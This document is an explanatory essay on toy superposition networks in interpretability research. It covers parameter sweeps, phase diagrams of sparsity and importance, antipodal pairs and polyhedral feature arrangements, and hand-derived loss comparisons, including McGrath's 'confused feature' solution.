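# Parameter sweeps and phase diagrams in toy superposition networks, and what is learned by manipulating them

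## The small network, the sweep and the question of what it is about

A toy superposition network is a very small neural network that researchers train on invented data to study *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is one independent property of an input, such as whether a photograph contains a car. Since 2022 researchers have trained thousands of these networks in parameter sweeps, changing one or two settings at a time and comparing the results. A sweep over two settings produces a map of which kind of solution occurs at each combination. Researchers call this map a phase diagram, after the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam.

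The sweeps revealed sharp boundaries between ways of storing features, arrangements of features at the corners of polygons and polyhedra, and a switch from memorizing examples to learning general features. Several groups have easily reproduced the basic findings. It is harder to say what the findings are about, because nobody built the networks to model any particular real system.

### Neurons that respond to several things

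A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce an error score called the loss. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, researchers don't know in advance what a given neuron will respond to and have to examine the trained network to find out.

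*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Many of its neurons responded to one recognizable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog, but others responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not because of some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and they make it harder to explain a network by tracing its connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that no one can consider separately.

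The same team found a hint of where such neurons come from. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Geometry gives the idea some support. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

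Polysemantic neurons are an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about their cause. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defends this distinction at length. The observation is secure. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. But polysemanticity can have other causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example. If two features are stored in two neurons, one each, and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. Yet the two directions are still at right angles, nothing is lost, and there are no more features than dimensions. A neuron may also appear polysemantic because it tracks a single concept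 that the observer does not recognize. A comment under the Alignment Forum post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Because it goes up both when things get warmer and when two gases mix, he records it as having two unrelated meanings.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would want to count the features the network really uses and compare that count with the number of neurons. But no list of those features exists for a trained network. Researchers can only estimate them from the network's activity or weights, and the estimates are disputed.

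In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard instead defined the features first and then trained a network on them. In such a network, they write, "we do know what the features are", so anyone can read from the weights how training has stored each one.

### The network and its data

An input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and each number is one feature. The experimenter chooses a sparsity S between 0 and 1. In each input, each xᵢ is independently zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density, p = 1 − S, is the probability that a feature is active, so at p = 0.01 a feature is active in one input out of a hundred on average. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how heavily an error on that feature counts.

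This recipe reflects three beliefs about features in the world. The first is that most features are rare, since most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The second is that there are far more features than a network has neurons, and the third is that some are much more useful than others for a given task. The even spread of values between 0 and 1, by contrast, is a choice that Elhage and colleagues call arbitrary in a footnote, where they say an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

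The network squeezes the n numbers into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them. The squeezing is a multiplication by a table of weights W:

h = Wx

Each column of W, written Wᵢ, is a direction in the hidden space, and h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. To restore the input, the network uses the same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) for every feature, and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone:

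x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over features and inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues give a reason for each part of the network. The compression is linear because, under the superposition hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction. Using W twice makes clear which direction belongs to each feature. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, which is the best available guess. The ReLU is included because, in a real network, a function of this kind follows wherever a layer uses its features.

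The diagonal of the n-by-n matrix WᵀW holds the squared length of each feature's direction, ‖Wᵢ‖², and the other entries hold the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ between directions. To copy every input perfectly, the network would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That requires n directions at right angles, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m. If the network learns to store more than m features anyway, some overlaps are nonzero, so an active feature also registers along the directions of others, an error called *interference*.

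### What the ReLU filters out

Two features and one hidden dimension are enough to show superposition. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions (an *antipodal pair*), and let the bias be zero.

| Input x | Hidden value h | Before the ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

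In the first two rows, only one feature is active. Its projection onto its partner's direction is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the output equals the input. In the third row, both features are active and partly cancel in h, which makes the output off by 0.5 on each feature. No decoder could reconstruct both this input and (0.3, 0), because they produce the same h.

So the pair produces no error unless both features are on at once. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for features that are simply on or off, each on with probability p. Both are on with probability p², and the network then gets both wrong, so the expected error is 2p². If the network instead gives the whole dimension to one feature and outputs zero for the other, it is wrong whenever the neglected feature is on, so the expected error is p. The pair has the lower error whenever p is below one half. Its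 relative advantage grows as the features become sparser, because the chance that both are on falls faster than the chance that either one is. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.02 and 0.1; at p = 0.01 they are 0.0002 and 0.01.

Shi and colleagues show that without the ReLU, the best linear readout of h recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because each feature's partner always contributes as much to h as the feature does. With the ReLU, the recovered share approaches 100% as p goes to zero.

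The same trick works with three features in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes every overlap −½. An input of (0.6, 0, 0) becomes (0.6, −0.3, −0.3) before the ReLU and (0.6, 0, 0) after it. But if all three features are active at the same strength, their directions add up to zero, and the hidden layer is the same as for an input of all zeros.

Overlaps can also be positive, and the ReLU alone doesn't remove the interference they cause. If two unit-length directions overlap by 0.2, one feature at full strength produces a false signal of 0.2 in the other's output. A bias of −0.2 cancels it but also lowers the true values by 0.2, which training can partly offset by lengthening the directions.

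How much of the loss do coincidences account for in a larger network? Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are active. With 20 features at p = 0.1, about 69 percent of the inputs that are not empty have two or more features active. At p = 0.001 the figure is about 1 percent, and the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with a single active feature. For such an input, with the active feature at full strength, the loss summed over features is

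Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and Elhage and colleagues call it *feature benefit*. The second is interference. For a network without the ReLU they adapt an older result on linear networks and get nearly the same expression:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Unlike the ReLU version, the linear version squares every overlap, so a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one. For the antipodal pair, with equal importances of 1 and no bias, the first sum in the linear expression is 0 and the second is 2, which is worse than the loss of 1 from storing one feature and dropping the other. In the ReLU expression, both sums are 0. A linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, and what it learns amounts to principal component analysis, the standard statistical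 method of keeping the few directions that matter most.

### How a sweep works

To run a sweep, a researcher fixes n, m, the importances and the details of training, and varies one other setting, usually the sparsity. For each value of that setting, she fills W with small random numbers and trains on freshly generated inputs until the loss stops falling. She repeats this from different random starting weights because training can settle in a local minimum that isn't the lowest one. Very small networks are surprisingly prone to this, and Elhage and colleagues found two hidden dimensions much harder to train than three. She keeps the run with the lowest loss and works out what kind of solution it is before moving on to the next value.

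The number of training runs and how they are used vary between experiments. For their phase diagrams, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks per point, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. For one set of networks with five hidden neurons, they trained a thousand at each sparsity and showed only the best. The best of a thousand runs is good evidence of which arrangement gives the lowest loss, but weaker evidence of what a single run will produce, and people train large networks in a single run. Elhage and colleagues report that the typical solutions for the five-neuron networks were often similar to the best one.

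Features are classified mainly by two numbers. The first is the length ‖Wᵢ‖, which is close to 1 if the network stores feature i and close to 0 if it does not. The second is the sum of the squared projections of the other features' vectors onto the direction of feature i. This sum is 0 if feature i has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the signal for i as strongly as i itself does. Comparing losses between networks trained at different sparsities would be of little use, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

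The first sweep in *Toy Models of Superposition* has n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden dimensions and importances Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature is 70 percent as important as the one before. The first five features account for about 83 percent of the total importance, and the twentieth is about a thousandth as important as the first. An interactive page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, lets anyone rerun the experiment at seven densities from 1 down to 0.001, with or without the ReLU.

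At density 1, where every feature is active in every input, the network gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and does not represent the other fifteen, as a statistician would expect. The bias for each of those fifteen settles at that feature's average value. WᵀW has ones in the first five diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else.

As the data become sparser, the network stores a sixth feature, then more. Superposition begins among the less important stored features, where errors add little to the loss, while the most important features keep dedicated dimensions. It first appears as antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, as in the example with W = [1, −1]. At higher sparsity, more crowded arrangements replace the pairs and increasingly important features share dimensions, until every feature is in superposition.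 By then, some features overlap positively, and the biases have become negative to suppress the resulting interference.

The linear network stores the top five features at every sparsity. It differs from the other network only in lacking a ReLU, so the comparison isolates the ReLU as the cause of the difference in results. The result doesn't depend on the particular sizes. With 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9ⁱ, Elhage and colleagues got what they describe as essentially a rescaled version of the same picture. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced the basic results before or soon after publication, several of them with their own code written from a description in a draft. The finding is therefore very well supported for networks of this kind trained on data of this kind.

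### What the network is about

Elhage and colleagues describe the input x as the activity of a larger, ideal network in which every feature has its own neuron. That network is imaginary, and they did not take the sparsity, the importances or the spread of values from measurements of any existing network. They list estimating the sparsity and importances among their open problems.

Some of the invented properties matter. In the basic setup the features are independent, unlike features of real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on records of which of 10,000 common words occur together in stretches of Wikipedia text. With these correlated inputs, interference sometimes helped the network reconstruct its input. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so a signal that leaks from one to the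 other helps to restore it. When the hidden layer was small, or when training penalized large weights, words with related meanings ended up close together, whereas the standard account predicts that they would be kept apart. Prieto and colleagues note that such clusters have also been seen in real language models. (The 2022 paper had also tried small sets of correlated features and found that they sometimes sit side by side.) The Alignment Forum post instead questions the toy network's loss, which penalizes any positive interference, however slight. A large network presumably learns to ignore small amounts of it, and the post suggests that this difference could make the toy wrong in a way that matters.

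Researchers still treat the toy network as a stand-in for real ones. Elhage and colleagues call their toys "useful proxies" for the superposition they suspect in real networks, but say in the same paper that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the setup "essentially a model organism for superposition", likening it to the fruit flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals. Unlike those species, the toy network was created for research.

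A scientific model usually has a *target*, a real system or kind of system that it is meant to represent and is judged against. The target of an engineer's scale model of a harbor, for example, is the harbor. The toy network has made-up inputs and a made-up loss, and it wasn't copied from any original. It is supposed to be a proxy for a feature of real networks that its makers only suspected was there when they built it. Yet people who run the sweeps learn things, some of which surprise them. Is that knowledge about large trained networks, and if so, what justifies applying it to them? Is it about a wider class of possible networks, which may or may not include real ones? Or is it only about the toy, which would make the toy what some philosophers call an epistemic artifact, something built that people learn from by manipulating it?

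## The map of sparsity and importance for two features in one dimension

The sweep with 20 features shows that superposition sets in as features become rarer, but it doesn't show exactly what triggers it for a given feature. The features differ in importance, many have to fit into the same five dimensions, and changing how the network stores one alters the room left for the others. Elhage and colleagues therefore reduce the problem to two features and one hidden dimension, which leaves one feature over that they call the "extra" feature. The network can leave it out, store it in superposition with the other feature, or give it the whole dimension and leave out the other feature.

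### The experiment

The first feature always has importance 1. The extra feature has importance I, which runs from 0.1 to 10 along one axis of the map. The density p, which is the same for both features, runs from 1 down to 0.01 along the other axis. Each point averages the best nine of ten networks, and its color shows how long the extra feature's direction is and how much it shares that direction with the first feature.

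The map has three regions. In two of them, the features are dense, and the network gives its one dimension to the more important feature and ignores the other. These two regions differ in whether the extra feature is more or less important than the first. In the third region, the features are sparse enough that the network stores both as an antipodal pair. How sparse they need to be depends on how unequal their importances are.

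### Working out the map by hand

A network with only two weights has few plausible solutions, so Elhage and colleagues also calculated which one should have the lowest loss at each point on the map. They called this a "toy model of the toy model" and compared W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. Their formulas are in a separate notebook. The derivation here is new and omits the bias to keep the algebra short.

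If the network ignores the extra feature, it outputs zero for that feature, so the error is the feature's value. An active feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its square is ⅓ on average. The extra feature is active with probability p and has importance I, so the expected loss is Ip/3. Likewise, the expected loss from ignoring the first feature is p/3.

The pair errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The error on each feature then equals the smaller of the two values, such as 0.5 for the input (0.8, 0.5). The smaller of two uniform numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and its average square is

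∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(⅓ − ¼) = ⅙

Weighting the two errors by 1 and I gives an expected loss of p²(1 + I)/6.

| Weights | What the network does | Expected loss without a bias |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | Ignores the extra feature | Ip/3 |
| [0, 1] | Ignores the first feature | p/3 |
| [1, −1] | Stores both as an antipodal pair | p²(1 + I)/6 |

The pair is better than ignoring the extra feature when p < 2I/(1 + I), and better than ignoring the first when p < 2/(1 + I). It is the best option only when both conditions hold. Replacing I with 1/I turns one condition into the other, so the map is symmetric about I = 1 on a logarithmic importance axis.

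At p = 0.1, the first condition becomes I > 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, and the second becomes I < 19, so the pair has the lowest loss even if one feature is almost 19 times as important as the other. The experiment's importance axis runs only from 0.1 to 10, so the pair has the lowest loss along the whole axis at this density and at every other density below 2/11, or about 0.18. At p = 0.5 it has the lowest loss only for I between ⅓ and 3, and at p = 0.9 only between about 0.82 and 1.22. The region of superposition is a wedge that narrows as the features become denser and ends at p = 1 and I = 1, where all three candidates have a loss of ⅓.

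Leaving out the bias has little effect on the hand-made map where features are rare, but it makes the map a poor guide at its dense edge. With a bias, the network can output the average value of an ignored feature instead of zero, which lowers the loss for ignoring that feature from Ip/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). At p = 0.1, this is a 7.5 percent reduction and moves the lower boundary from about 0.053 to about 0.057. At p = 1, the reduction is 75 percent.

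The boundaries also depend on feature values being spread uniformly. With the on-off features of Shi and colleagues, the density limit for equal importances was ½ instead of 1. For unequal importances, the first condition becomes p < I/(1 + I), half the density allowed above. The limits are lower because two on-off features cancel completely when both are on, while two uniform values usually leave a remainder.

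### Why the change is abrupt

With p again fixed at 0.1, suppose the extra feature's importance I rises from zero. The loss from ignoring that feature starts at zero and grows by 0.033 per unit of importance. The loss from representing both features starts at 0.0017, because the extra feature occasionally interferes with the first, and grows only a twentieth as fast. The two losses are equal at I ≈ 0.053. The better solution is [1, 0] below that value and [1, −1] above it.

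Both solutions have the same loss at the crossing, so the lowest achievable loss does not jump, but its slope and the weights do. The extra feature's weight goes from 0 to −1 without passing through −0.5, because W = [1, −0.5] isn't one of the solutions whose loss lines cross. The same thing happens at I = 19, where the rising loss of the pair meets the constant loss of ignoring the first feature.

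Physicists call this a first-order transition. Ice and water, for example, have the same free energy at the melting point, and on either side of it one of them has less. Elhage and colleagues use the term in that sense for their calculated map, since the derivative of the lowest loss is discontinuous where the curves cross. They use "phase change" more generally to mean only a "discontinuous change". They explicitly set aside the technical sense, in which a discontinuity arises in the limit of an infinitely large system, and a two-feature model is far from that limit. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) report a transition in the stricter sense in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They trained the same kind of network with 10,000 features and found that the share of features stored rises smoothly to one as the hidden layer widens. This transition is continuous, and it is strictly sharp only in a limit.

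The argument from crossing curves compares only three fixed weight settings, so any change in which setting is best must be a jump. A trained network can have any weights, so the calculation alone cannot rule out a smooth change from [1, 0] to [1, −1].

The trained networks could have settled on intermediate weights, yet they produced much the same three regions as the calculation. To Elhage and colleagues, the change between regions looked like a real phase change. The replications at Redwood Research and DeepMind included these maps. The trained map is blurry around the point where the three regions meet. Averaging could contribute to this, because if some of the nine networks ignore the extra feature and others pair it, their average length falls in between even though no single network has that length. A more complete calculation showed that averaging isn't the only cause.

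### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features and two hidden dimensions, again varying the importance of one extra feature. They now considered four candidate solutions. The network can ignore the extra feature or ignore one of the others. It can also pair the extra feature with one of the others in one dimension and give the remaining feature its own dimension, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension.

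The losses follow from the ones above, again without a bias and with importances 1, 1 and I. Ignoring the extra feature gives a loss of Ip/3, and ignoring one of the other two gives p/3. Pairing the extra feature with one of the others gives p²(1 + I)/6, and pairing the other two gives p²/3. If I is below 1, pairing the extra feature gives a lower loss than pairing the other two, and the boundary between pairing it and ignoring it is p = 2I/(1 + I), as before. If I is above 1, pairing the other two gives the lowest loss at every density below 1.

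So the extra feature never shares a dimension once it is the most important of the three. With I = 5 and p = 0.1, it is in superposition in the smaller network but has a dedicated dimension in the larger one. Its importance and density are the same in both networks, but the larger one has two less important features that can share a dimension instead.

Elhage and colleagues mention a fifth solution that they did not consider, in which all three features share both dimensions. In the symmetrical case, the features are equally important and their directions are 120 degrees apart. Two features that are active together then interfere less than an antipodal pair would, because their directions are less opposed. The same integral as before gives an average squared error of 1/16 per feature instead of 1/6. But three pairs can now interfere instead of one. For very sparse data, the total error is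 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for an antipodal pair plus a feature with its own dimension. Omitting the fifth solution therefore does not change the map in this case, at least where the data are very sparse.

### A solution missing from the list

The shortlist of three weight pairs for two features was less reliable, as Tom McGrath of DeepMind showed in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He calculated the expected loss for every possible pair of weights, also without the bias. To do this, he treated inputs that are exactly zero separately and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs for which its argument is positive. He could then search the whole loss surface for its lowest points.

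Many of the lowest points are close to the three candidates. But when the features are dense and both are important, the lowest point is near w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, so the two features point in the *same* direction. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

Such a network outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both features, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Given (0.8, 0.5), it returns 0.65 twice and is off by 0.15 on each feature, while the antipodal pair is off by 0.5 on each. Given (0.8, 0), it returns 0.4 twice, while the antipodal pair would reproduce the input exactly. Averaging is therefore a good strategy if both features are usually active together and a bad one if usually only one is active.

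McGrath's comment describes the solution without giving a formula for its loss, but we can derive one from the errors on the two features, which are (x₁ − x₂)/2 and its negative. At I = 1 their squares add up to (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which averages to the variance of a single feature, p/3 − p²/4. That is below p/3 at every density, so averaging always has a lower loss than ignoring a feature when the two are equally important. It has a lower loss than the pair when p/3 − p²/4 < p²/3, or p > 4/7.

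| Density p | Ignore one feature, p/3 | Antipodal pair, p²/3 | Average both, p/3 − p²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | **0.003** | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | **0.083** | 0.104 |
| 4/7 | 0.190 | **0.109** | **0.109** |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.213 | **0.107** |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | **0.083** |

The table lists losses for equal importances and no bias, with the lowest in each row in bold. The last row provides a check, because at p = 1 the inputs are two independent uniform numbers. Their squared difference averages ⅙, and half of that is 1/12, or 0.083.

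For other importances, the loss from the same weights is multiplied by (1 + I)/2. The pair's loss changes by the same factor, so averaging has a lower loss than the pair above p = 4/7 for any importances. The averaging region therefore replaces the entire upper part of the wedge in the three-candidate map. It also extends into the areas on either side, where the network ignored a feature in that map. At p = 1, it stretches from I = 1/7 to I = 7.

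It is less clear how much of this applies to the trained networks, because they had a bias. With a bias, ignoring one of two equally important features gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as averaging them. With unequal importances, ignoring the less important one gives a lower loss than averaging. The new solution's advantage over ignoring a feature thus comes from the missing bias. A network that can't output a constant uses one feature as a rough estimate of the other. The same thing happens on a smaller scale elsewhere in the bias-free map, where [1, 0] is never quite a minimum because changing it to [1, ε] for a tiny positive ε lowers the loss by about εIp²/2. This fits McGrath's observation that the exact solutions can differ numerically from the candidates they resemble.

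His loss surfaces also help show whether the changes are really abrupt. The transition between the pair and the confused solution appears to be discontinuous. Elsewhere, the lowest point moved smoothly across the surface as the sparsity changed, which he said explained the blurry part of the trained map. So some boundaries are really sharp, while others look sharp partly because of the shortlist.

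Some of the surfaces have two minima. Near a transition, training can reach the lower one from a much smaller range of starting weights than the higher one, so a network may settle in the worse solution. A map made from trained networks therefore shows where training ends up, which Shi and colleagues distinguish from a comparison of the best possible solutions. Using ten networks per point reduces this problem but does not remove it.

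Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized the features could line up like this without being correlated. The solution surprised them even though the problem has only two weights and they had designed the network, trained it at every point of the map and calculated the losses of the obvious candidates.

### What the axes hide

The choice of axes can mislead in the same way as the choice of candidates. In the map, both features always have the same density, so it is natural to conclude that the network stores the extra feature once *that feature* is rare enough. But suppose the first feature has density p₁ and the extra one has density p₂. Ignoring the extra feature then costs Ip₂/3, and the pair costs p₁p₂(1 + I)/6. The p₂ cancels, and the pair beats ignoring the extra feature when

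p₁ < 2I/(1 + I)

Whether the extra feature is worth adding depends on how rare its partner is. The extra feature's own density does not affect this choice, because making it rarer reduces the benefit of storing it and the harm it does to its partner by the same proportion. The original sweep could not have shown this because it varied both densities together. It also held the activation function fixed, so it could not show that function's effect. Redwood Research found that the maps look quite different with other activation functions.

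The rule for sorting solutions into classes can give misleading results when training is unfinished. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, mapped the same network with 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features, replacing importance on the second axis with the ratio of features to dimensions. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension at any sparsity. Yet at S = 0.99 the first sweep classed about 82 percent of the features as superposed, because the networks had not finished training. Rare features appear in few batches and so are slow to learn. When Bal trained for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension.

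Bal reported a new regime called "diffuse sharing" at the opposite corner, with 160 features and S = 0.99. Bal classified features by the fraction of a dimension each one gets, which is 1 for a dedicated feature and ½ for each member of a pair. Features in this corner got about 0.08. Bal treated features below 0.1 as possibly not stored, but these features had long direction vectors.

This regime is probably an artifact of the formula. Elhage and colleagues scale a feature's direction to length 1 before measuring how much the other features overlap with it, but Bal's formula omits that step. The omission gives a perfect score of 1 to a feature whose direction has shrunk almost to nothing, a blind spot Bal notes. It also explains an impossible entry elsewhere in the map, where 40 dense features all count as having dedicated dimensions in a layer with only 20. Restoring the step multiplies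 the score by the squared length, about 1.40, which raises it from 0.08 to about 0.11. That is above the cut-off and close to 0.125, the share each feature would have if 160 features divided 20 dimensions equally. On this reading, the features are in ordinary but very crowded superposition.

### What the map establishes

The sparse half of the two-feature map still holds, even if the list of candidate solutions is incomplete. The pair, which represents both features, has a lower loss than ignoring either one, so another candidate might beat the pair but could not make ignoring a feature the best choice. A short derivation of the losses supports this result, and trained networks reach the same solution. For two independent features with these values and this loss, sharing the dimension beats ignoring a feature once the features are sparse enough, and the more unequal the features are, the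 sparser they must be.

The formula also explains why superposition in the 20-feature sweep began among the less important of the stored features. Suppose the network has stored five features and is about to add a sixth, which must share a dimension with one of them. Pairing it with feature j gives a loss of p²(Iⱼ + I₆)/6, which is lowest when j is the fifth feature, the least important one already stored. If importance falls by 30 percent at each step, the hand-made condition allows that pairing at any density below about 0.82, whereas pairing the sixth feature with the first requires a density below 0.29. The 0.82 figure is rough because it lies in the dense range, where the missing bias matters, but the order matches what Elhage and colleagues observed.

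## The polygons and polyhedra found by varying sparsity

Superposition was a single region on the map for two features. In larger networks, Elhage and colleagues found that it covers many distinct arrangements, including pentagons and tetrahedra. They found these by making all the features identical, so that sparsity was their only property left to vary.

### A curve with flat stretches

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions at many feature densities. In each run, every feature had the same density and an importance of 1. They estimated the number of stored features using ‖W‖², the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors, since each stored feature adds about 1 to it. They plotted m/‖W‖², the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature.

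The curve of dimensions per feature falls as the features become rarer, because the network stores more of them. It stays near 1 while the features are dense, then near ½ over a wide range of densities. With 30 dimensions, these levels correspond to 30 and 60 stored features. The team inspected the weights on the lower flat stretch and found the features in antipodal pairs. As long as the number of features, n, is much larger than the number of dimensions, m, adding features leaves the curve unchanged, and doubling m doubles the number stored.

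### The fraction of a dimension that a feature gets

An average of ½ does not show that every feature gets half a dimension, since a mixture of dedicated and crowded features could have the same average. The team therefore defined a measure for a single feature, its *feature dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network stores feature i. The denominator sums the squared projections of all features, including i, onto the direction of i, so it roughly counts the features that share that direction. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, and a feature the network does not store gets 0.

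For directions of length 1, the overlap between two features depends only on the angle between them. The two features in an antipodal pair have an overlap of −1. In a triangle, every overlap is −½. In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbors 72 degrees away, with overlaps of 0.309, and two features 144 degrees away, with overlaps of −0.809. In a tetrahedron, which has four corners in three dimensions, every overlap is −⅓.

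| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)² | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.111 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8/3 | 3/8 |

In each case, the dimensionality is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. A square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees, so that each upper corner lines up with the middle of a lower edge. Its dimensionality is exactly 3/8 at one height and slightly lower at others.

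When Elhage and colleagues plotted every feature's dimensionality against density, the points clustered at these five fractions and at 0, but not at 1, where the original curve had a flat stretch. In fully dense data, all the features vary equally, so any 30 directions at right angles capture as much variance as any others. The network learns arbitrary directions that mix many features, and each of the 400 features gets about 30/400 of a dimension.

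The plot changed how the team understood superposition. They compared it to ice, which people usually treat as one phase of water although it has many crystal structures.

### Charges on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how equal electric charges settle on a sphere when they repel one another. Two charges settle at opposite poles, three form a triangle around the equator, and four form a tetrahedron. Eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube.

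The connection comes from the loss on inputs with a single active feature. Suppose that a fixed number of features have length 1, the others have length 0 and the biases are zero. The feature-benefit term is then constant. Only the interference is left to minimize, and it depends only on the angles between the stored directions:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Training spreads the feature vectors over a sphere, much like the charges in the Thomson problem, but it minimizes a different energy. Charges repel each other at any distance, whereas two features at least 90 degrees apart add nothing to the energy.

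That difference helps explain the long flat stretch at ½. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and the only way to fit 2m is as m antipodal pairs at right angles. A network with 30 dimensions can therefore store 60 features without any error on inputs with one active feature. A 61st feature forces some overlaps to be positive, so adding it reduces the loss only when the data are considerably sparser.

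The same energy favors the antiprism over the cube. Both shapes have eight corners in three dimensions and can give every feature a dimensionality of 3/8, so the fraction alone does not identify the shape. In both, each corner's squared overlaps with the other seven add up to 5/3. But positive overlaps contribute 0.33 to this sum in the cube and only 0.26 in the antiprism, and the ReLU removes the contribution from negative overlaps when a single feature is active.

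Five charges on a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. When five features in three dimensions take this arrangement, those at the triangle's corners each get 2/3 of a dimension and those at the poles each get 1/2, because the triangle's plane is perpendicular to the axis through the poles, so the two groups do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues accordingly found no cluster at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the space equally. Seven charges similarly form a pentagon and a pair. Geometers call such a combination a *tegum product*.

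Shapes from ordinary three-dimensional space may appear in a network with 30 dimensions because the network divides its space into small blocks at right angles to one another, each holding a pair, a polygon or a polyhedron. Elhage and colleagues suggest, without proof, that blocks keep the loss low because an active feature can disturb only the few others in its block, so several disturbances rarely add up on the same output.

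### Why the fractions add up to m

The team also noticed that the dimensionalities of all the features add up to about m when the features are packed efficiently "in some sense". Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained this in a comment published with the paper. He used the *leverage score*, a quantity from numerical linear algebra:

τᵢ = max over unit vectors x of (Wᵢ·x)² / Σⱼ (Wⱼ·x)²

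For any direction x, the fraction is feature i's share of the total squared projection onto x. The feature's leverage score is its largest share along any direction. By a standard result, the leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is m if the network uses all its dimensions.

Feature dimensionality is the same fraction with x fixed at feature i's own direction. It therefore cannot exceed the leverage score, and the dimensionalities cannot add up to more than m. Zhang pointed out that the two measures roughly agree when the directions are spread so evenly that the total squared projection is about the same along every x. Two features 60 degrees apart in a plane are packed inefficiently. Each has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, so the total is only 1.6. Yet each has a leverage score of 1, because x can be chosen at right angles to the other feature, whose projection is then zero.

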